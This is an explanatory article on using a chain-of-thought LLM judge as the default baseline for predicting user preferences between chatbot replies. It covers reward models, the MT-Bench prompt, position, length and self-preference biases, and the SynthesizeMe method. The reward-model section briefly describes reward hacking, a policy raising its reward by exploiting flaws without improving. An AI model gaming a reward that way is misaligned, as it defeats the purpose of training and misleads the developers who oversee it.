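# Chain-of-thought LLM-as-a-judge as the default baseline for predicting which chatbot reply a user prefers

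## Asking a language model which of two replies a person would prefer

An LLM-as-a-judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, usually text written by another model. Researchers turned to the technique because human judgments are expensive to collect, while setting up a judge takes little more than a written instruction. One of its harder uses is predicting which of two candidate replies the person in a conversation would prefer. In the simplest version, the prompt contains no information about that person beyond the conversation. Researchers who work on personalised chatbots use this version as a baseline that a new method has to beat.

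### Preference pairs

In an invented example, Marta asks a chatbot, "I have one free day in Lisbon. What should I do?" and it drafts two replies. Reply A suggests, in two sentences, taking an early tram up to the old quarter of Alfama and then going out to Belém for the afternoon. Reply B is four hundred words long and includes an hour-by-hour schedule, advice on tickets, several restaurants and a plan for rain. Marta, who is reading on her phone at a tram stop, picks A. Jonas asks the same question a month before his trip, gets the same two replies, and picks B.

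Each reply is a completion, meaning text that a model generates in response to a prompt. A preference pair consists of two completions for the same conversation and a record of which one a person chose. Marta and Jonas have produced two preference pairs with identical text and opposite labels. Datasets usually mark the completions "chosen" and "rejected", but Lambert (2025) cautions in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" often means only better than the alternative on offer. For example, both replies about Lisbon could be accurate, or both could recommend visiting a museum on a day it is closed.

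Developers collect such choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which Lambert gives as one of the main intuitions for why comparisons work so well. Some developers pay annotators to compare replies. Others show ordinary users two replies, as the public site Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) does with replies from competing models. Some forms also ask how strongly the person prefers one reply, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training on it.

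### Judges and their verdicts

A judge can stand in for the person who makes the comparison. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the technique, writes the process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate texts and R is the result. The number of candidates fixes the format:

- **Pointwise (n = 1).** The judge receives reply A alone and outputs a score, say 7 out of 10. A separate call scores reply B.
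- **Pairwise (n = 2).** The judge receives both replies in one prompt and names the better one. Some researchers ask for a score for each reply instead.
- **Listwise (n > 2).** The judge receives several replies, perhaps five different plans for Lisbon, and puts them in order.

A reply with the higher pointwise score may not win a direct comparison. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), another survey, describes a judge that scores one output 5 and another 4, yet does not consistently pick the first when comparing the two directly. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The pairwise format has a practical advantage for predicting a person's choice, because the data already consist of choices between two replies and a researcher can check each verdict directly against the record. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) uses the same format, which it describes as prompting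 a model to choose the better of two candidate texts.

Many judge prompts also instruct the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. The early version of the method added a phrase such as "let's think step by step" to the prompt. A judge's chain of thought is typically a short comparison. For the Lisbon question, the judge might write that the user has a single day and the second reply covers meals, tickets and weather, so the second reply is more useful. It then gives its verdict, or final choice, which here is "Second". An influential 2023 judge prompt, written for the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, already included an instruction to give a short explanation before the verdict. The order matters because a language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so a verdict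 that follows the reasoning depends on the reasoning too.

When the model reaches its verdict, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities form the judgment distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a model that gives "Second" 55% and "First" 45% outputs "Second", just as it would if "Second" had 99%. The output therefore doesn't show whether the verdict was close or confident. Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes decoding greedy, and Lambert describes this as a common trick for reducing the variance of a judge's ratings. With pointwise scores, greedy decoding also produces ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score replies from 1 to 9 and kept only the most probable score. On the benchmark RewardBench, without a chain of thought, GPT-4o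 gave both replies the same score in 17% of comparisons, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%.

Pairwise judging is prone to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a completion because of where it appears in the prompt. If a researcher swaps the two Lisbon replies and the judge outputs "Second" both times, it has picked B once and A once, and its verdicts depend more on the order of the replies than on their content. A common precaution, which Wang and colleagues follow, is to run the judge once in each order and combine the results, which doubles the number of judge calls. If the two verdicts contradict each other, they still don't show a real preference, and the researcher can at best treat the case as a tie or look at the probabilities behind the verdicts.

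### Reward models

Before anyone asked a general-purpose model for a verdict, developers predicted preferences with a reward model, and they still do. A reward model scores completions by how much people are likely to prefer them. In its usual form it is a language model with a small extra output layer, so that it takes in a prompt and one completion and returns a single number instead of text. Developers train it on preference pairs with a formula named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons:

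P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two completions. If the reward model gives the brief Lisbon reply 1.2 and the long one 2.0, the difference r_A − r_B is −0.8. Since exp(0.8) is about 2.23, the probability that a person picks the brief reply is 1 / (1 + 2.23), or about 31%, which leaves 69% for the long one. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 11.2 and 12.0 would give the same prediction, and equal scores give 50%.

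Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose. With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 for Jonas, who chose the long reply, and 1.17 for Marta, who chose the brief one. Training on Jonas's choice widens the gap between the two scores, while training on Marta's narrows it. If these two replies were the only data, and 69 of every 100 users chose the long one, the two effects would balance at a gap of 0.8.

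A reward model's output therefore gives more information than a judge's verdict. If the long reply had scored 5.2 against 1.2, the formula would give it a 98% chance of winning, but a pairwise judge with greedy decoding would output "Second" in both cases. Separate scores also make it easier to compare many replies. A reward model can rank a hundred replies with a hundred scores, whereas judging every pair would take 4,950 comparisons. This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the chatbot being trained, called the policy, generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Because the reward only approximates what people want, a policy can increase it by exploiting its flaws without getting any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

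A language model judge needs no preference data to get started. But Lambert reports that judges, even those trained specially for judging, still tend to score lower than conventional reward models on benchmarks built for reward models.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula and adds that real data often violate them. Preferences must be transitive, a single number must capture the worth of a reply, and the probability that one reply is preferred to another must depend only on the difference between the two replies' numbers. Choices must also be independent across pairs, with no "annotator effects". The last condition matters most here because it rules out differences between the people choosing. A standard reward model has no input for the person, so it treats Marta's and Jonas's choices as noisy measurements of the same taste.

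### Accuracy, and what a baseline is for

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the person's recorded choice. If a judge picks the reply Marta chose in 6 of 10 pairs, its accuracy for her is 60%. Flipping a coin would get 50% on average, so a judge with 55% accuracy gets only five more verdicts right per hundred than guessing would.

A score like that means little without a comparison. Suppose a research group summarises Marta's earlier choices in a profile, adds the profile to the judge's prompt, and reaches 62%. The profile may have helped, or the model may have been able to reach 62% without it, because most people, Marta included, choose the reply that answers the question better. To find out, the group has to run a baseline, which is the same model judging the same pairs without the profile.

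Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, call their version of this method "Default". They show a model the conversation and the two completions, and tell it to reason with a chain of thought and pick a preference. "Default" here means that the prompt contains no user profile, no demographic details, and no examples of earlier choices by this user or anyone else. A judge that gets such information about one user is a personalised judge.

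The default judge is also "untuned", meaning that nobody has trained it on preference pairs from the dataset used to test it. Ryan and colleagues, by contrast, trained reward models on all the choices in their datasets except the pairs held back for testing. Those reward models also have no information about the individual user, but they have been fitted to what users of that platform tend to choose. If a personalised judge beats the default judge but loses to such a reward model, information about the person helps, but less than a large stock of other people's choices.

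Even an untuned judge starts with some standard for a good reply, because the language model behind a chatbot has usually gone through preference training. Lambert describes the result of that training as a match to the average preferences of many annotators, so the judge's standard is probably closer to the crowd's than to any one person's.

### Why two reasonable people choose differently

Neither Marta nor Jonas made a mistake. She needed something she could act on before the tram came, and he wanted material for planning. Ryan and colleagues separate a reply's content (such as its opinions and recommendations) from its presentation (including style, formatting and length). They point out that a choice alone doesn't show which of the two decided it. Marta, for example, may have wanted a short reply or may have wanted to go to Belém.

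Some evidence, much of it indirect, suggests that tastes of this kind differ from person to person. Ryan and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Chatbot Arena users based on their choices, then sorted the descriptions into groups. The largest group, "Analytical Depth", held 93 descriptions, while "Clear and Concise" held 46. The descriptions are a model's guesses about people, so the counts are suggestive at most. *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark for how likable users find a chatbot, includes "Always Brief" and "Always Elaborate" among its user types, along with a type that matches the length of the other party's messages. Its designers chose these types, so the benchmark does not show how common each one is.

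*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) describes a comparison in which human annotators' agreement was 0.779 on which of two texts better answered a prompt, 0.641 on which was closer to a given author's style, and 0.400 on which would be most useful to them for copy-editing. The lower agreement on the style question fits the idea that people agree more readily about substance than about style, although judging how closely a text matches someone else's style is a different task from saying which style one likes. Psychology may eventually help predict which replies different people prefer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) presents the hypothesis that people with a high need for cognition, roughly an enjoyment of demanding thought, will prefer detailed replies, but a default judge has no such information about the user.

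This limits the default judge's accuracy, however well it reasons. In the example of 100 users, 69 choose the long reply. The judge receives the same text for every user, so with greedy decoding and a fixed order it always gives the same verdict. Choosing the long reply makes it 69% accurate on this question, with errors for Marta and 30 others, while choosing the other reply makes it 31% accurate. No judge that lacks information about the users can expect to do better than 69% here, and if the users were evenly split, the best expected accuracy would be 50%.

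A judge's score therefore depends heavily on which pairs the researchers keep. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on MT-Bench using only the 1,132 comparisons, out of 1,814, on which the human judgments were unanimous. GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts matched about 86% of them. These comparisons fairly test general quality, meaning the merits on which nearly everyone agrees. For example, a reply that sent Marta to the wrong city would lose. Individual preference shows up mostly in the 682 comparisons that the researchers set aside. If Marta consistently wants shorter replies than the majority does, a judge could do very well on the unanimous comparisons and still be wrong about her preferences most of the time.

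## The 2023 judge prompt tested on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The MT-Bench comparisons that Wang and colleagues reused come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that made judging by language model standard practice. Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 with thousands of human votes. They wanted a cheap way to rank chatbots, because the standard tests, many of them multiple-choice, could not distinguish chatbots that people liked from the base models they were built on. They were not trying to predict one person's choice, which matters when interpreting their agreement figures.

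### Two collections of human votes

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not fine-tuned for conversation. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. They call these voters experts. The voters read nearly the same instructions as the judge and were also asked to use the tie button sparingly.

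Chatbot Arena users ask their own questions and vote before learning which models wrote the two replies. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them. Arena voters know why they asked their questions, so their votes are more like Marta's choice at the tram stop than a graduate student's vote on a stranger's question is.

### The prompt and the rule for both orders

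Under the pairwise prompt, the model must "act as an impartial judge" of two AI assistants' answers to a user's question and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. The prompt lists six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Depth and level of detail both favour the long Lisbon reply that Jonas chose. The prompt has no instruction to work out what this particular user might want.

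The judge has to compare the answers and write a short explanation before giving its verdict. It should be as objective as possible and not let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names influence it. The verdict is a single letter in double square brackets (A, B, or C for a tie), which a program can extract. Weaker models struggled to follow this format, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, got it wrong 22.5% of the time.

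The question and the two answers come last in the prompt, with labels marking where each answer starts and ends. For follow-up questions, a single prompt contains both complete conversations. When the turns were split across separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes referred to the wrong assistant's earlier answer.

To deal with position bias, Zheng and colleagues judged each pair of replies in both orders and recorded contradictory verdicts as ties. They also mention assigning positions at random and judging each pair once, which halves the number of judgments. Over many comparisons the bias then roughly cancels out, which is enough for ranking two chatbots, but the verdict on a single pair may still depend on which reply came first.

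### Agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly selected judges, for example GPT-4 and one human voter, give the same verdict on a randomly selected question. They calculate it once with ties as a third verdict and once with all ties excluded.

| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, first question | 66% | 85% |
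| Two experts, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an expert, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, follow-up | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena user | 64% | 87% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

The study's best-known claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. For the first MT-Bench question, this left 859 of 1,343 comparisons, so the 85% agreement rate applies to only 64% of the cases.

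This method also makes judges with a strong position bias look better than they are, because it drops comparisons where a judge contradicts itself instead of counting them as errors. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 scored 83% and Claude-v1 84%, not far behind GPT-4, but only about half of their comparisons counted, against 63% of GPT-4's.

A judge that tends to side with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that outputs A agrees with two of the three voters. GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts, against 81% between experts, therefore doesn't show that it judged better than they did. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the majority vote with individual experts, which gives 90% agreement on the first question with ties left out.

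### From the average voter to one user

These figures are a poor guide to how well the judge would predict Marta's choices, because many of the MT-Bench pairs were easy to judge. For one question about how central bank bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B gave three nearly identical lines about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B explained interest rates, inflation and employment. Almost anyone would choose Vicuna's answer. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. If both Lisbon replies come from good chatbots, the 70% end of that range is the better guide.

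A judge can also have high average agreement while predicting the preferences of one group of users badly. If it matches three quarters of users 95% of the time and the remaining quarter 55% of the time, barely better than chance, its overall agreement is 85%. Researchers could not identify such a group from the Arena sample, because its 3,000 votes came from 2,114 internet addresses, or about 1.4 votes each. Ryan and colleagues later grouped Arena votes by user, which makes it possible to test predictions for individual users.

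The MT-Bench experts had instructions to be objective, so their votes measure a shared idea of quality more than personal taste. When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Showing an explanation makes sense if an expert has overlooked a mistake, but it would not suit Marta's choice, because a good argument for the four-hundred-word reply would not have given her more time before the tram came.

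### Position, length and the judge's own writing

In their main test of position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. They then checked whether each judge gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4 was consistent in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first position. Claude-v1 also favoured the name "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants.

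In one pair of answers about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 called whichever came first more detailed and gave plausible specifics both times. Explaining its verdict did not prevent this position bias and made the verdict look better founded than it was.

The warnings in the prompt also made little difference. With a shorter prompt that left out the warnings and the request for an explanation, GPT-4 judged two fewer of the 80 questions consistently and Claude-v1 one fewer, though GPT-3.5 judged six fewer. Adding three worked examples of good judging raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

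The test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, its verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped 98.8% of the time. Consistency also varied by type of question, at 86% for mathematics and coding, 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. Position bias is therefore worst when two replies are similar in quality and the question has no single right answer, as is true of many pairs where the choice depends on personal taste.

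To test whether judges prefer longer answers, the researchers padded 23 answers that each contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased the list items without adding information, and the researchers inserted the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, despite the instruction to ignore length, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. Because the padding only repeated existing points, the test doesn't show how a judge treats a longer reply that contains more useful material, as the long Lisbon reply does.

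The evidence that judges favour their own writing was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues said they had too little data to determine whether judges were biased towards their own answers.

### Grading mathematics

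GPT-4 also sometimes misjudged answers to math problems it could solve. One problem was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280, when asked directly. As a judge, it called an answer of $295 correct, then wrote out the right subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but added them to get $295.

The researchers tested three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the ordinary prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 cases. A chain-of-thought prompt, with an instruction to solve the problem independently before comparing the answers, reduced this to 6. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and the researchers included that solution in the judge prompt as a reference. The ordinary prompt already required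 an explanation, so the improvement from 14 to 6 came from the instruction to solve the problem first.

GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers even when told to solve the problem itself first. One question asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The answer is 19, the integers from −14 to 4. One assistant gave only the number 19, while the other wrote out a full derivation, found the right range and miscounted it as 20. GPT-4 was told to work independently, but it reproduced the faulty derivation almost line for line and ruled in its favour. When given only the question, it got 19. Both answers were already in the prompt when GPT-4 began its reasoning, so the detailed wrong solution was easy to continue. The reference method avoids this because the model solves the problem before it sees either answer. There is no equivalent method for a question of taste, because no separate calculation will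 produce the reply Marta prefers.

### The same weaknesses in newer judges

All of these scores come from models from early 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off or restricted where possible. With ties left out, the judges agreed with the MT-Bench experts between 79% and 85% of the time, no better than GPT-4 in 2023.

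JudgeBench has 350 pairs with objectively correct verdicts in areas such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 67% on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, scored 96%. Judges have become much better at recognising a correct answer, but they don't agree with the MT-Bench voters any more often. A likely reason is that the voters disagree among themselves, which limits how often any judge can agree with them.

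Norman and colleagues also argue that a figure like 85% exaggerates a judge's ability. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, so guessing gives a kappa of 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. They report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and put chance agreement at about one third. Those numbers are inconsistent, because 0.85 and one third give a kappa of about 0.78. The 2023 figure with ties counted, 66%, gives 0.49. Ties probably explain much of the gap, since their percentage leaves ties out and their kappa seems to include them. The judge agrees moderately with human voters once ties are counted.

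Position bias has shrunk in the strongest models. On MT-Bench, swapping the answers changed the verdict in under 4% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and in about 10% on average across the 17 judges tested this way. The answer pairs in the 2023 test were more alike, so the drop from GPT-4's 35% overstates the progress. Smaller models remain unreliable. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in 13% of cases on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. Running a judge repeatedly with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but had the largest position bias of all 21 models.

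The direction of the bias can vary as well. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first reply won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, the same model leaned towards the second position. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned that way far more strongly, with 794 of its 908 order-affected verdicts going to the second text and one to the first. A researcher therefore can't correct for position with a fixed adjustment. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still follows the 2023 rule, running its GPT-5.1 judge in both orders and recording a win only when the two verdicts agree.

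The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most about 0.01 for any judge. But they used a single prompt, and a correlation across ordinary pairs doesn't show how padding a particular reply would affect the verdict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. This could reflect sound judgment, bias or both, because longer medical answers may be better and the physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete.

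The same study gives much clearer evidence of self-preference than was available in 2023. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its own model puts it second, the bias is two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. The judges were not told which model wrote each answer, and revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, which suggests that they favour familiar style or reasoning. This bias could distort predictions of user choices when the judging model wrote one of the two replies.

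The 2023 tests did not cover language bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested seven judges on choosing between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, and the gaps were wider in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics. Most judges tended to favour English answers over those in other languages. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, could partly explain this, since judges tend to favour text that is more predictable to them. But perplexity correlated only weakly with the verdicts, and a preference for English remained when the answers had similar perplexity. If Marta had asked in Portuguese and one of the replies had been in English, the judge might have favoured the English reply for reasons unrelated to her needs.

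### The prompt in 2026

Despite these findings, researchers still use the 2023 prompt nearly unchanged. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) print it in full in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*. Their version keeps the impartial role, the six factors and the warnings, and still asks for an explanation followed by a verdict given as one of three letters. They use GPT-4.1 as the judge to compare chatbots trained with and without a new reward for good reasoning. They randomize the order of the replies in each pair instead of judging the pair in both orders.

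In one of their comparisons, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with the new reward won 51.25% of the time, lost 35% and tied 13.75%. Ties are fine for comparing two chatbots, but a preference pair has no ties, so a researcher who wants to predict the user's choice has to remove the tie option or decide how to score it.

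## The SynthesizeMe default judge: its prompt, step by step

The default judge that Ryan and colleagues tested has no tie option and must answer "First" or "Second", the same two outcomes that a preference pair can record. It has to predict which reply a person chose, whereas the 2023 judge had to decide which answer was better. Ryan and colleagues used this default judge both as the baseline for SynthesizeMe, their method of writing a profile of each user from earlier choices, and as the first stage of that method.

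### Inputs and outputs

Ryan and colleagues built the judge with DSPy, a Python library for writing programs that call language models. Programmers using DSPy write a signature instead of a whole prompt. The signature names a task's inputs and outputs and describes the task in a few sentences. The 2023 paper *DSPy* compares it to a function's type signature, which defines what kind of data the function takes in and returns.

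The default judge has three inputs, all plain text:

- **conversation**, everything that came before the two replies
- **first_completion**, the reply in first position
- **second_completion**, the reply in second position

It has two outputs. The first, **reasoning**, is free text. The other is **preference**, for which "First" and "Second" are the only allowed values.

The signature that Ryan and colleagues published lists only the preference as an output, but their full prompt puts the reasoning field before it. DSPy's chain-of-thought module probably added that field. According to DSPy's source code, the module inserts a text field named "reasoning" before the declared outputs, then runs the ordinary prediction module on the extended signature. A researcher could therefore remove the reasoning, and keep the task description unchanged, by running the ordinary module on the original signature.

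### From the signature to the prompt and back

A DSPy component called an adapter converts the signature into two messages. The system message contains general instructions, and the user message contains the case to judge. Together they make up the full default prompt, in this order:

1. The system message starts with the names and descriptions of the three input fields.
2. The two output fields follow, with the allowed values for the preference.
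3. A template shows all five fields in order. Each has a marker above it, made of the field's name inside hash signs and double square brackets, and another marker ends the response. A note says that the preference must match "First" or "Second" exactly, with no extra characters.
4. The system message ends with the description of the task.
5. The user message contains the conversation and the two completions, each under its marker.
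6. A last line repeats the order of the response: reasoning, preference, end marker.

Ryan and colleagues wrote the task description and the short field descriptions, and DSPy generated the rest of the prompt. They call the printed version a snapshot because DSPy decides the layout when the program runs.

To read the verdict, the current version of DSPy searches the response for the markers, splits the text into fields and checks the preference against the allowed values, as DSPy's *Adapters* explains. If the markers are missing or malformed, DSPy by default sends the request again and asks for JSON, a common format for structured data. Small models may not keep to the required format, according to DSPy's documentation, so this fallback matters most for judges like Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest that Ryan and colleagues tested.

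The program extracts the verdict without checking it against the reasoning. Suppose the brief Lisbon reply came first and the long one second. If the judge argued for the long reply but then wrote "First", the program would record that it chose the brief one.

Ryan and colleagues report greedy decoding for SynthesizeMe on the Llama models. They don't give a setting for the default judge, but it shares a signature with SynthesizeMe, so it probably uses greedy decoding too. Greedy decoding fixes both the chain of thought and the verdict for a given prompt, so the judge doesn't sample alternatives. With the Qwen models, they ran the default judge five times and got slightly different results, so its output was not fully deterministic.

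### Predicting a choice instead of rating replies

The task description begins by asking which completion "the human judge is more likely to prefer". Here "judge" means the person who made the choice, whose decision the model must predict. The model should use any context it has to learn about the person. If it has none, the description says that speculating can be useful and "It's okay to be wrong". Its reasoning should include one to three guesses about the person's preferences or persona, and draw on the conversation, the completions and anything the user wrote.

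The 2023 prompt required an impartial comparison on six factors such as accuracy and depth. Under that prompt, a judge can justify a verdict by saying that one reply is more complete. The default judge must also explain why this user would want the more complete reply. Suppose a user types "quick q, what's a good substitute for buttermilk". "Quick q" suggests that the user is in the middle of cooking, and the default prompt encourages the judge to use that clue. A judge using the 2023 prompt might ignore it and prefer a long comparison of five substitutes.

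A judge can also predict that the user will choose the reply it would rate lower on quality. If one reply is much friendlier but contains a mistake the user probably won't notice, a judge could reasonably predict that the user will choose it, even though the other reply is better.

However, asking a different question doesn't give the judge any more information. When the conversation contains few clues, the judge has to guess from the model's general assumptions about who asks such things, and those guesses may be no better than stereotypes.

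The prompt probably permits the judge to be wrong partly because SynthesizeMe also uses it to produce explanations. A bold guess does little harm there, because the method discards explanations that led to a wrong verdict. The baseline has no such filter, so every wrong verdict lowers its accuracy.

### A worked judgment

The following judgment is invented. The conversation field contains the question "I have one free day in Lisbon. What should I do?" The brief reply is the first completion and the long one is the second. The judge writes:

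> The user has only one day and asks an open question. They may be visiting Lisbon for the first time, since they don't name any places. They may be planning ahead and want to make the most of the day. Or they may already be out and want a quick answer, since the message is short. The first completion is easy to act on but has only two stops. The second has times, meals and an alternative for bad weather, which would help a first-time visitor planning a trip.

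The judge's verdict is "Second", which matches Jonas's choice but not Marta's. Its reasoning included the guess that the user might already be out, as Marta was, but nothing in the conversation showed that this guess was right.

If a researcher now swaps the replies to check for position bias, the judge has to change its verdict to keep picking the long one:

| Position of the long reply | Verdict | Reply picked | Matches |
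|---|---|---|---|
| Second | "Second" | Long | Jonas |
| First, no position bias | "First" | Long | Jonas |
| First, with position bias | "Second" | Brief | Marta |

In the biased case, the judge's reasoning might look just as sensible as before. The judge could make the same three guesses and conclude that someone who writes such a short message probably wants a quick answer. Because the guesses support different replies, the judge can use them to justify either one.

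Ryan and colleagues ran five judges on each pair in both orders when choosing pairs for their benchmark. They don't describe doing this when scoring the default judge. If the judge sees each pair in only one order, position bias adds errors to its score.

### Design choices in an untuned judge

Although the default judge is untuned, its accuracy still depends on choices that the researchers made:

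- **Wording.** They could have asked for five guesses about the person, or for none.
- **Order of the fields.** They could have put the preference before the reasoning, in which case the judge would be explaining a verdict it had already given.
- **Decoding.** They could have sampled several chains of thought and taken a majority vote, or used the probabilities of "First" and "Second" instead of only the more likely word.
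- **Model.** The main tests used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Further tests used Qwen, GPT and Gemini models.

DSPy's prompt layout is another such choice. DSPy can format the same signature with field markers, JSON or XML tags, and a model may handle one of these better than another.

Ryan and colleagues put far more work into wording the instruction that SynthesizeMe uses to write user profiles. They used MIPROv2, an automatic optimiser that rewrites instructions and selects examples to go with them. It generated 20 candidate instructions and 20 sets of examples, then ran 30 trials to find a combination whose profiles most improved on the default judge's accuracy. The instruction selected for the 8-billion-parameter Llama describes a detective who needs a user persona to solve a case full of "eerie and surreal events".

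SynthesizeMe reports no similar search for the default judge's instruction, which might also have improved with one. Some of the optimised profile's advantage over the default judge may therefore come from the extra optimisation. That optimisation can't explain gains from the version of SynthesizeMe that adds only examples of the user's earlier choices and no profile.

### How SynthesizeMe builds on the same prompt

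SynthesizeMe typically starts from 5 to 15 preference pairs per user. Ryan and colleagues put each user's conversations in chronological order, then use the first half to generate explanations, the next 20% to check them, and the last 30% to test the finished judge. If Marta had ten conversations with one pair each, they would use five pairs for explanations, two for checking and three for the test.

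**Bootstrapped reasoning.** The method runs the default prompt on the pairs set aside for explanations. The model doesn't see which reply Marta chose, so it has to predict her choice instead of justifying a known answer. The method keeps the reasoning along with the pair if the model's verdict matches her choice, and discards the reasoning otherwise. It would keep the reasoning from the worked judgment above for Jonas but discard it for Marta.

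The method does this ten times with different random subsets of the pairs and keeps the set of explanations that gives the best predictions on the checking pairs. One sentence in the paper says the method rejects reasoning that improves these predictions, but this must be a slip, because the formula selects the highest-scoring set. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* describes the same general technique, in which a program collects its own successful runs and reuses them as examples in the prompt.

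A correct verdict is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is correct. Even if the judge guessed at random, the method would keep about half of its explanations. The judge might also predict Marta's choice correctly because it assumes she wanted to see Belém, when she only wanted something short.

The check on held-back pairs is weaker than it seems when there are so few of them. With two pairs, guessing at random gets both right a quarter of the time. If all ten trials guessed independently at random, at least one would get a perfect score about 94% of the time. Ryan and colleagues list overfitting to a handful of choices among the main difficulties of the task.

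**Persona.** In one more call, a model reads the surviving explanations and choices and writes a short description of the user, which Ryan and colleagues call a persona. The persona depends heavily on which model writes it. For one user, the 8-billion-parameter Llama described someone who values usefulness over elaborate or very detailed replies. The 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote that the same user likes detailed, practical information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the user dislikes wordy explanations. If this user had asked the Lisbon question, the larger Llama's persona would have supported choosing the long reply, and Gemini's the brief one.

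Ryan and colleagues also compared personas with what users had said about themselves. Participants in PRISM, one of their two datasets, had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched one of these statements. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 56.1% of personas matched the right user's statement, compared with about 46% to 47% for a random user's. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but much of their content would fit other users nearly as well.

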